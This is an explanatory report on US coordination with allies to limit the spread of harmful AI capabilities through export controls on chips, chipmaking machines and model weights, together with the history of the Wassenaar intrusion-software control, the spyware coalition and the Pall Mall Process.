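# How the United States works with allies to stop dangerous AI from spreading

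## What can spread, how it spreads, and why allies matter

Since the early 2020s the United States has tried, with allied and partner governments, to keep AI capabilities that can do serious harm away from hostile states, criminals and terrorists. Its main legal tool is the export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before sending a listed item to a given country or person, or for a given use. The United States needs partners because no single country makes everything that advanced AI requires. The supply chain runs through Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China's progress much unless the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment cooperate.

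"Malicious AI" here means AI that someone uses to do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or working on a weapon. The term describes a use and is not a legal category. A model that finds security holes for a network's owner will find the same holes for an attacker. "Proliferation", a word from nuclear weapons policy, means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Governments can rarely catch harmful use in time, so they try to control the things that make it possible, though most people who want those things are harmless.

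Misuse has already happened. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about thirty targets and had broken into a few. Both accounts come from the company and cover only its own service, so they give little idea of how common such misuse is. The worst fears remain hypothetical. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a Brookings Institution collection by American and Chinese specialists, Chan worries most about AI helping people without expertise to make a biological weapon, but he cites no case of anyone having done so.

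### Five things that can spread

**Chips** are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. They are physical goods, so customs officers can in principle stop shipments, as can the few companies able to make the most advanced chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. SMIC is Chinese, so part of the supply is already outside any American coalition. A chip's owner can also rent its computing power to a customer in another country without moving the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026). "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.

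**Chipmaking machines** matter because a country that has them can make its own chips. They are bulky, few companies build them, and the factories that use them need spare parts and servicing. The governments of the countries where those companies operate can block sales, and for some of the most important machines, that government is a U.S. ally.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a file of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weights spread when somebody steals or leaks them, or when the developer lets anyone download them (an "open-weight" model). Only the developer is well placed to prevent the first copy from getting out, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Scher, who works at an institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state,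 though he does not test this judgement. The law adds little protection. A January 2025 rule put certain model weights under export control, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

**Access to a running model** doesn't require having its file, because the user sends requests over the internet and the developer's computers send back answers. Chan puts the price of access to a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, at several hundred dollars. The developer can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. A government can also restrict access, as the United States did in June 2026 with an export control on two Anthropic models. But a customer can permanently copy some of the model's abilities by training another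 model on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

**Know-how** is what researchers carry in their heads, such as how to prepare training data, which methods work and which waste money. It spreads through publications, conversations and job offers. Employers can keep some of it secret, but Scher observes that the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to guard. He also cites a study of the methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Testing whether a method still works at full size takes far more computing power, so chip controls slow research down, but they can't stop people from coming up with new methods.

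### Hostile states, criminals and terrorists

A hostile state that wants its own frontier models needs tens of thousands of chips every year, while a fraud gang needs only a subscription, or an open-weight model and a rented computer. Chip controls may therefore hold back a rival's military programme without affecting the gang. Customer checks can catch the gang, but an intelligence service has the means to steal the weights and run the model itself.

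Export control specialists faced this problem long before AI. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a panel compared the Soviet military with the spread of chemical weapons, which involved many more countries and much simpler, more widely available technology. The panel concluded that controls that made sense against Soviet weapons programmes might be ineffective and unreasonably burdensome against chemical weapons.

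The choice of partners changes as well. American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models, according to Chan. He wants the two governments to agree on common safeguards so that criminals and terrorists can't pick whichever country's models have the weakest ones. A coalition against China can't provide such an agreement. State and non-state adversaries are also connected. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, points out that models, data, skilled people and open-source tools all move between state and private hands. A capability that a coalition denies only to governments may still reach them through a company or a contractor.

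### How a US export control works

An American exporter starts with the Commerce Control List. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a guide for Congress, explains that the list has nine categories and that every item on it has a classification number. That number and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Nearly everything of American origin falls under the regulations, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also refuse a licence for an unlisted product if it is going to a military use or to a known weapons proliferator.

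If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS. Within nine days BIS must decide, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Departments that disagree can appeal through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The departments must finish within 90 days, though requests for information can pause that deadline. The President has no deadline. An exporter who breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation.

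The list determines what needs a licence, while a separate policy determines how readily the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one. An administration can change that policy without changing the list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

American controls also apply to an item after it has left the country. The export control statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, by foreigners as well as Americans. A dealer in Malaysia who bought a controlled American chip may need a US licence to resell it. Under the November 2026 rule, even a chip already lawfully in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if the operator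 begins to rent out enough computing power to a Chinese-owned company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

An export can take place inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rules on these "deemed exports" are the part of the system that applies most directly to know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) exempt permanent residents of the United States, certain protected individuals, and object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4% of all the licence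 applications it received. About 44% of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals.

The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest, because it extends US controls to goods that foreigners make abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (November 2024 version) places a foreign product under US jurisdiction if it derives directly from specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment derives from US technology or software. Most versions of the rule also add a test of where the product is going or who will use it.

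A factory in an allied country might make an advanced AI chip to a local company's design, with neither the chip nor the design ever having been in the United States. The seller still needs an American licence if a key machine on the production line derives from the specified American technology and the seller knows that the chip is going to China. The version of the rule for advanced computing also covers sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China.

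### Why one country's control leaks

A government may restrict an export to deny the buyer something, to keep its own companies from being the suppliers, or to show disapproval. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, separates these aims and notes that coordination matters most for denial. A country acting alone can stop its own companies from supplying a buyer, but the buyer can still get the product if other countries keep selling it.

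Suppose a buyer in a controlled country buys 100 units of a good each year, 60 from American firms, 30 from firms in allied countries and 10 from firms elsewhere. The United States then bans its firms from selling to this buyer. Firms in other countries may sell more to replace the lost American supply, which specialists call backfill. Assume that every firm still allowed to sell can double its sales to this buyer.

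| Who controls | Buyer's loss without backfill | Buyer's loss with backfill |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States only | 60 | 20 |
| United States and allies | 90 | 80 |

Under the US-only control, backfill raises allied sales to 60 units and other sales to 20, so the buyer still gets 80 units and loses only 20. Under the allied control, the remaining firms' sales rise from 10 to 20, so the buyer loses 80. To fully restore the buyer's supply, sales by firms outside the control would have to reach 2.5 times their original level under the US-only control and 10 times under the allied control.

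The American ban doubles the sales that the ally's firms would lose if the ally joined in. Before the ban, they would have lost 30 units. With the ban in place, they could be selling 60 units, so they would lose 60. The American firms lose their 60 units whatever the ally decides.

Re-export also weakens a US-only control, even if nobody produces more. If a trader in a third country buys 20 units from an American firm and secretly ships them to the restricted buyer, that buyer's loss falls from 60 units to 40. American law forbids the resale, but American officials have no police powers in the port where it happens, so they need the local government to inspect the cargo.

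The example oversimplifies by treating all units as equally good, when the American product may be the best by a wide margin. It also leaves out that even a leaky control can raise the price the buyer pays, which is why Casey calls such controls less effective rather than ineffective. He adds that a tight coalition makes any hostile supplier left outside it more important, and in the example that is the supplier with 10 units. The arithmetic doesn't work for model weights, because a single supplier outside the coalition can copy the same file to every buyer, whereas each chip can go to only one.

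Over time, the buyer may also learn to make the good itself. A 2007 US Defense Department study found that export controls on space technology had helped create foreign competition, often from allies, though Casey notes that some analysts dispute this. There is little evidence on the total cost to the American economy. Older studies estimated the direct losses at between 0.007% and 0.2% of US national income, a range too wide to support firm conclusions.

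In the U.S. Code, Congress describes multilateral export controls as "most effective", warns that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective, and requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020), a Washington think tank, argues that besides matching their control lists, allied governments must share the objectives behind a control, and all must enforce it clearly and keep it up to date.

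### Persuasion, reward and compulsion

An ally like the one above needs a reason to give up 60 units of sales. Washington can persuade, reward or compel it, and usually combines these methods.

Persuasion means convincing the ally that the danger is its own as well. Park describes Japan's 2023 decision to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment in this way. The decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and business leaders feared retaliation from Beijing and the loss of Chinese customers. Persuasion takes few resources, but it lasts only as long as the ally believes that Washington will keep to the policy itself, which matters to Japanese firms that have given up Chinese orders. Park thinks that reports of a split in the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling AI chips designed for the Chinese market have damaged that belief.

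Washington can reward allies for cooperating. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which Casey places within a wider American strategy that included foreign aid and freer trade. One reward today is easier licensing. Fergusson and colleagues describe an exception that lets American firms send many controlled items to trusted countries without an individual licence if the recipient accepts conditions on resale. Park proposes that Washington also offset the uneven losses that its controls impose on allied economies. In the example, Washington would have to offer the ally something worth 60 units of sales, which may be expensive.

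Compulsion means punishing refusal or removing the choice to refuse. In 1951 Congress barred military, economic and financial assistance to any country that did not embargo strategic shipments to the Soviet bloc. This was a threat to governments that already depended on American aid, although it could also be described as a conditional reward. The foreign direct product rule is blunter because it binds an ally's companies whether or not their government has agreed.

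But it binds them only while they rely on American technology, and it gives them a reason to stop. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs complained of a similar effect in 1983, in a report that Casey quotes. The committee found that repeated American controls had led foreign buyers and manufacturers to avoid depending on American products, and that foreign competitors had taken advantage of this.

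## Hacking software: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the coalition against spyware

Hacking software resembles an AI model more than a chip, because people can copy it for free and both attackers and defenders use it. To limit its spread, governments added it in 2013 to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. From 2021, the United States also blacklisted companies that sell spyware (software that secretly reads the contents of a phone or computer) and worked with other governments on standards for the spyware trade.

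### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996, two years after the Cold War embargo committee CoCom closed. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had 41 members when it took up hacking software, and India became the 42nd in December 2017. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not. Several of the best-known spyware companies began in Israel, which is outside the group but draws on the Wassenaar lists for its own controls.

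Members propose changes to the lists each year, and a proposal needs consensus before the December plenary meeting can approve it, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains. Each government is then supposed to put the change into its own law as soon as possible. The change has no legal force in a country until then, and the Arrangement has no penalty for delay. Members also decide for themselves which export licences to grant. Other members can object to a sale, but they have no veto like the one CoCom members held over each other's sensitive exports.

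Wassenaar appeals to Washington because American companies face the same rules as their competitors in other member states, so those competitors are less likely to take the sales that American companies give up. The model also appeals to some people who want controls on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts Wassenaar among the precedents for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI.

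### The intrusion software control of 2013

Britain proposed the control after repressive governments were found to have European surveillance products. According to the legal website Just Security, the drafters wanted to curb products such as FinFisher. Its maker marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through flaws in software updates. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, notes that the sellers advertised their ability to get past security software. FinFisher's maker boasted of bypassing 40 antivirus systems.

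The drafters built their definition on that feature. "Intrusion software" is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude some ordinary tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find faults in their own code.

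The control covers equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. When a police force buys spyware, the program installed on the suspect's phone is the intrusion software. The controlled products are the console an officer uses to run it and the system that builds and sends the infection.

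The rule defined malicious programs but placed its controls on other items, for good reason. Controlling the programs themselves would have turned anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone into an exporter, and it would have hindered antivirus companies, which constantly send one another samples of malicious code. But readers found the separation between the definition and the controlled items confusing, and Access Now, a digital rights group, attributed part of the controversy to it.

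### Why security researchers objected to the American draft

The European Union put the control into its law at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS published a draft American rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The draft expressly covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weak points. The "technology" it controlled included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

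BIS planned to look favourably on exports to most foreign branches of American companies, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It proposed a presumption of denial for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

The draft would have required licences for ordinary security research. Suppose a researcher in California discovers a flaw in a German company's program. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short piece of code that gets past the program's protections and makes it run a harmless command. Her code fits the definition of intrusion software because it defeats a countermeasure and changes the program's normal path. It is also a zero-day exploit, because the company doesn't yet know about the flaw. Her notes on how the code works are technology for developing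 intrusion software. Under the draft, she would have needed a licence to send those notes to the German company and, because of the deemed export rules, another to discuss them with an Indian colleague at the next desk.

American export rules generally don't cover published information, so the researcher could more easily have posted her findings online, where attackers would read them, than told the one company able to fix the problem.

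The other objection was delay. BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to fill in, but the government's review could take up to 90 days. Companies under attack exchange details of the attacker's methods within hours, often between offices in several countries.

BIS seems to have suspected some of this, because in the draft it asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research and their ability to protect networks. The Federal Register recorded 264 comments. The objections were strong enough that BIS never put the draft into force, and in 2016 the American government went back to the other members to renegotiate the Wassenaar text.

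### The repairs of 2016 to 2021

Renegotiating the control required the consent of all the members, several of which had already made it law. In a small first change, "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with". Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement on list changes up to 2016 show the control on products for the "generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software. The old wording could be read to cover a tool that exchanges signals with malicious code to study it, whereas only someone running an attack, real or simulated, needs to command such code.

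In December 2017 the members agreed on the exemptions that researchers had wanted most. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. They also no longer apply to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack.

The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. BIS kept the Wassenaar definition and added a broad exception that lets companies send the controlled products to most of the world without applying for a licence. Most sales to government users in countries such as China and Russia still need one. The exception also doesn't apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break into systems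 without the owner's permission.

Both repairs left the description of the software almost unchanged and dealt with what people do with it. This was probably unavoidable, because an exploit written for a criminal can be identical, line for line, to one written for a security tester. A definition based on what the code does will therefore cover both. The two cases differ in who receives the code and whether the target's owner has agreed, which can't be determined from the code itself.

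A definition of dangerous AI models would raise the same difficulty, and probably a second one. The Wassenaar control covers products "specially designed" for intrusion software. A general-purpose AI model that can write exploits is not specially designed for that purpose, so the control would probably not cover it, even though it would cover a penetration tester's specialised tool.

There is still a reasonable case for the control. A licence requirement makes a spyware company tell its government who the customer is, and gives prosecutors an offence to charge if it doesn't. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling surveillance software, the very product the drafters had in mind, to Turkey without a licence. But the charges came almost ten years after the control was adopted, when the business was already insolvent. Criminals who write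 their own tools don't apply for licences, and Israeli exporters are regulated by a government outside the Arrangement.

*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), an academic reassessment after the exemptions, found that many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools remained unsolved. That seems right. The exemptions removed the worst of the damage to defenders, but there is little evidence of how many harmful sales the control has prevented.

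### Consensus since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the consensus rule a much bigger obstacle. Many other members now want to deny Russia advanced technology, but Russia has a veto over the lists they would use. Members have continued to agree on technical amendments. Their negotiations are confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell who blocked a proposal. But some members have stopped waiting for consensus on important new technologies. The United States and several allies have put matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment into their own laws. This approach is called plurilateral control because a chosen group adopts it without needing everyone's consent.

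The intrusion software control remains in place because the members adopted it before the breakdown. They would also need consensus to remove it or to rewrite it for AI.

### From blacklist to coalition

The United States began its campaign against spyware in November 2021 with a step that needed no other country's consent. The Commerce Department added the Israeli company NSO Group to its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending American-controlled goods or technology to the listed organisations without a licence. NSO makes Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages, track its location and switch on its camera. TRT World's *US adds Israeli spyware company NSO Group to trade blacklist* reports that the department also listed Candiru, another Israeli company, and companies in Singapore and Russia, and presented the decision as part of its human rights policy. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware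 Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the department would, by default, refuse licences for exports to NSO and Candiru.

The listing restricts what NSO can buy from America, but it does not stop NSO from selling Pegasus to a foreign government under an Israeli licence. The United States can control its own purchases, however, and in March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware if it poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order leaves agencies free to use other spyware.

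That same week the United States and ten other governments issued a joint statement on spyware. They committed to limit their own use, prevent exports to buyers likely to misuse the software, and share information. In February 2024 the State Department announced it would refuse visas to people involved in misusing spyware. That April it applied the policy to 13 people who had developed or sold spyware, or were close relatives of people who had. The Treasury also imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Predator, a rival to Pegasus.

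Britain and France started a separate initiative, the Pall Mall Process, at a conference in London in February 2024. It deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a wider category than spyware. techUK (2025), a British trade association, includes vulnerability research and exploit development in this category, so the definition again covers defenders.

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) handles this better than the Wassenaar drafters did. It is voluntary and focuses on customers and conduct. Governments that support it agree to limit each export to a specific user and a defined lawful purpose, to consider the risk of internal repression before granting a licence, and to look for ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from government contracts. The code warns against using export controls to hinder legitimate security work, and encourages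 governments to define legitimate uses, such as penetration testing and programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still sees gaps in the code, which neither prohibits governments from buying high-risk spyware nor requires them to tell a software maker when they buy or exploit an unknown flaw in its product. The Center also worries that the code's references to controls on researchers could bring back restrictive licensing.

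The number of governments supporting each text has changed as follows. The figures for the joint statement in early 2025 and for the code at its launch come from CyberScoop.

| Date | Text | Governments |
|---|---|---:|
| March 2023 | Joint statement on spyware | 11 |
| March 2024 | Joint statement on spyware | 17 |
| Early 2025 | Joint statement on spyware | 23 |
| Early April 2025 | Pall Mall code for states | 21 |
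| Late April 2025 | Pall Mall code for states | 25 |
| December 2025 | Pall Mall code for states | 27 |
| November 2026 | Pall Mall guidelines for industry | 14 |

The United States was on the list of 25, and Israel was not. The membership is deliberately small. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, quoted in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), contrasts this with earlier cyber diplomacy that gathered many states and achieved little. Pall Mall's supporters include countries that host parts of the spyware business, such as Italy, Luxembourg and Ireland, and countries where serious abuses occurred, such as Poland, Hungary and Greece. Paulus also says that drafting the code led governments to debate their own use of these tools for the first time.

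### Effects on the market

Nobody has shown that the market has shrunk. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities connected with spyware in 42 countries, which gives an idea of the trade's size but not of whether it is growing. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought such tools. By April 2026, it estimated that about 100 countries had access to them. These figures don't suggest a decline, though they may not measure quite the same thing.

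The measures seem to have hurt the companies that Washington named. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that NSO paid at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, much of it for a campaign to get off the list. Some of that spending came before the listing, but a company is unlikely to fight this hard against a restriction that doesn't hurt it. In November 2025 NSO announced that its new chairman would be David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel and an old friend of President Trump. Friedman has promised to recruit American police forces as customers.

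Access to American buyers and investors may therefore be Washington's strongest leverage over this industry. For example, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon Solutions, the Israeli-founded maker of the spyware tool Graphite. The Biden administration suspended the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order. An American private equity firm then bought Paragon, and in August 2025 the Trump administration let the contract resume, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). NSO says that American investors have bought it too.

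American ownership gives Washington more power over how these companies behave. It also gives American investors a reason to lobby against using that power.

The Pall Mall Process has less influence over the worst sellers. In 2025 The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reported a complaint that the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern. The participants included the French defence company Thales and the security firm NCC Group, neither of which markets the kind of service governments use to hunt dissidents abroad. Human rights lawyers have a more basic objection. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former United Nations special rapporteur, told Panagiotopoulos that the process anticipates and encourages further use of spyware. The criticism has some force, since governments that write rules for buying a product have accepted that they will buy it. But about 100 countries already have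 access to these tools, and a ban that the main buyers refused to join would do little to protect the people those buyers target.

### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has kept most of the legal framework but eased some of the penalties, lifting sanctions on three people connected with Predator. In April 2026 the acting head of ICE acknowledged that he had approved the use of spyware, which he did not name, against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He said the agency was complying with the 2023 order. ICE's contract with Paragon had closed in January, and KUNR could not establish whether the agency still had access to Graphite another way. NSO was still on the Entity List in May 2026, and no announcement of its removal has followed. In September some members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary to add Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, to the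 list, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page.

The United States has stayed in the coalition. On 11 November 2026 it endorsed the first Pall Mall guidelines for industry, along with Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and eight other governments. Under the guidelines, companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards against misuse, and halt sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) notes in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that the guidelines carry no penalties. Any pressure to comply has to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export.

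Fourteen of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines at launch. The number may be low partly because it is an early count, since support for the code for states grew after its launch. But the code started with 21 supporters, and nobody has publicly explained why the guidelines started with fewer. Martin also recalls an older complaint that Britain and France want to restrict other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

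*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the rights group Access Now regrets the absence of mandatory "kill switches", which would let a seller disable a tool after a customer abused it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that governments are acting at home but have no common way to report what they have done, which is the most important problem for judging the coalition.

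The coalition has held in that its main members, including the United States, keep signing, but the case that they have kept to a common policy is much weaker. The United States lifted its sanctions on the three Predator associates and revived the Paragon contract while remaining in both agreements, and neither gave US partners a way to object.

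## Chipmaking machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

A chip factory builds dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, and another etches away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. The printing step, called lithography, limits how small a chip's features can be.

Companies in three countries make almost all the advanced machines for these steps. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes most of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. Nikon of Japan is its main competitor in the best DUV machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching. The Netherlands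 can therefore keep EUV machines out of China on its own, but an American ban on selling etching machines to China achieves much less if Tokyo Electron takes the orders.

### What each machine can print

A rule from optics gives the approximate width of the finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the factory's methods and rarely goes much below 0.3. The best DUV machines, called "immersion" machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. The lengths below are in nanometres (billionths of a metre).

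| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest line if k is 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |

A factory without EUV machines can make finer patterns by printing every other line in one exposure and the lines between them in another. But each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so more chips come out faulty. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

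### How the controls grew from 2019 to 2024

The bargaining began over a single EUV machine that a Chinese customer had ordered. ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it because the Wassenaar lists already covered EUV. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019, and the machine never shipped.

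Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. In October 2022 the United States acted alone, requiring licences to send American machines to Chinese factories that made advanced chips and for Americans to work for those factories. American toolmakers lost customers, but their competitors ASML and Tokyo Electron kept theirs because they could still sell from the Netherlands and Japan.

The United States then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow with controls of their own. In January 2023 officials of the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Japan's rule took effect that July and the Dutch rule in September. Both rules required licences for exports to a wide range of destinations without naming China, so each government could say that it was protecting its own security and not joining an American campaign.

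The Dutch rule covered only the newest of ASML's immersion machines. In October 2023 BIS announced that it would control two older models if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The American rule would not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for both models, and ASML began applying to it for them instead of to the US government.

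BIS used the same approach on a larger scale in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking machines made abroad, but exempted exports from about thirty countries whose controls it treated as equivalent, including the Netherlands and Japan. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. Exempt governments could still decide on their own companies' licences, as long as the United States accepted their rules.

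| Date | Government | What it newly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | American machines for advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including some for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and some deposition machines |
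| November 2023 | United States | ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two models, under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | Many foreign-made machines, except from exempt countries |

The allied rules on servicing remained looser than the American ones. American companies may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even if they could no longer sell the same machines there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

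### What happened in China

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their 2023 rules months before they took effect, and Chinese factories used the time to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch rule took effect. The Dutch government had also issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines until the end of the year. Not all of the increase was stockpiling, since ASML said it was also filling old Chinese orders that it had lacked the capacity to meet.

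China's buying continued. It accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports a share of 29.1% for 2025 and an expected share of about 20% for 2026. These later figures are shares of all ASML's sales, including servicing, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

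Estimates of the number of machines are less certain. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than double the number at the end of 2023, but does not say who made it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

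These machines let China make AI chips, but inefficiently. People in the industry told the Hindustan Times that about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable when factories make them with these older machines, compared with a usual 80%. The 40% figure is an estimate, not a published measurement. If it is right, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of good chips, in addition to the extra exposures. David Dai of Bernstein, a broker, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the machines they have.

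The number of Chinese chips has still kept growing. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes further controls, claims that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It gives no source, and a count of processors doesn't measure how powerful they are. On this evidence, I think the EUV ban has held back the quality of Chinese chips, while the later, partial DUV controls have done much less to limit their quantity.

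Chinese chipmakers are also buying more Chinese machines. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Lithography seems to lag behind. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in spring 2026 that nobody had confirmed that the SSA/800-10W, a scanner from the Chinese company SMEE, was being used in production. The controls probably encouraged Chinese factories to buy locally, but they can't account for the whole increase, because Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2019.

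### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 36 to 8 that month.

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that day that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Her anonymous sources expected the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical advice on the act by November but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers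 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

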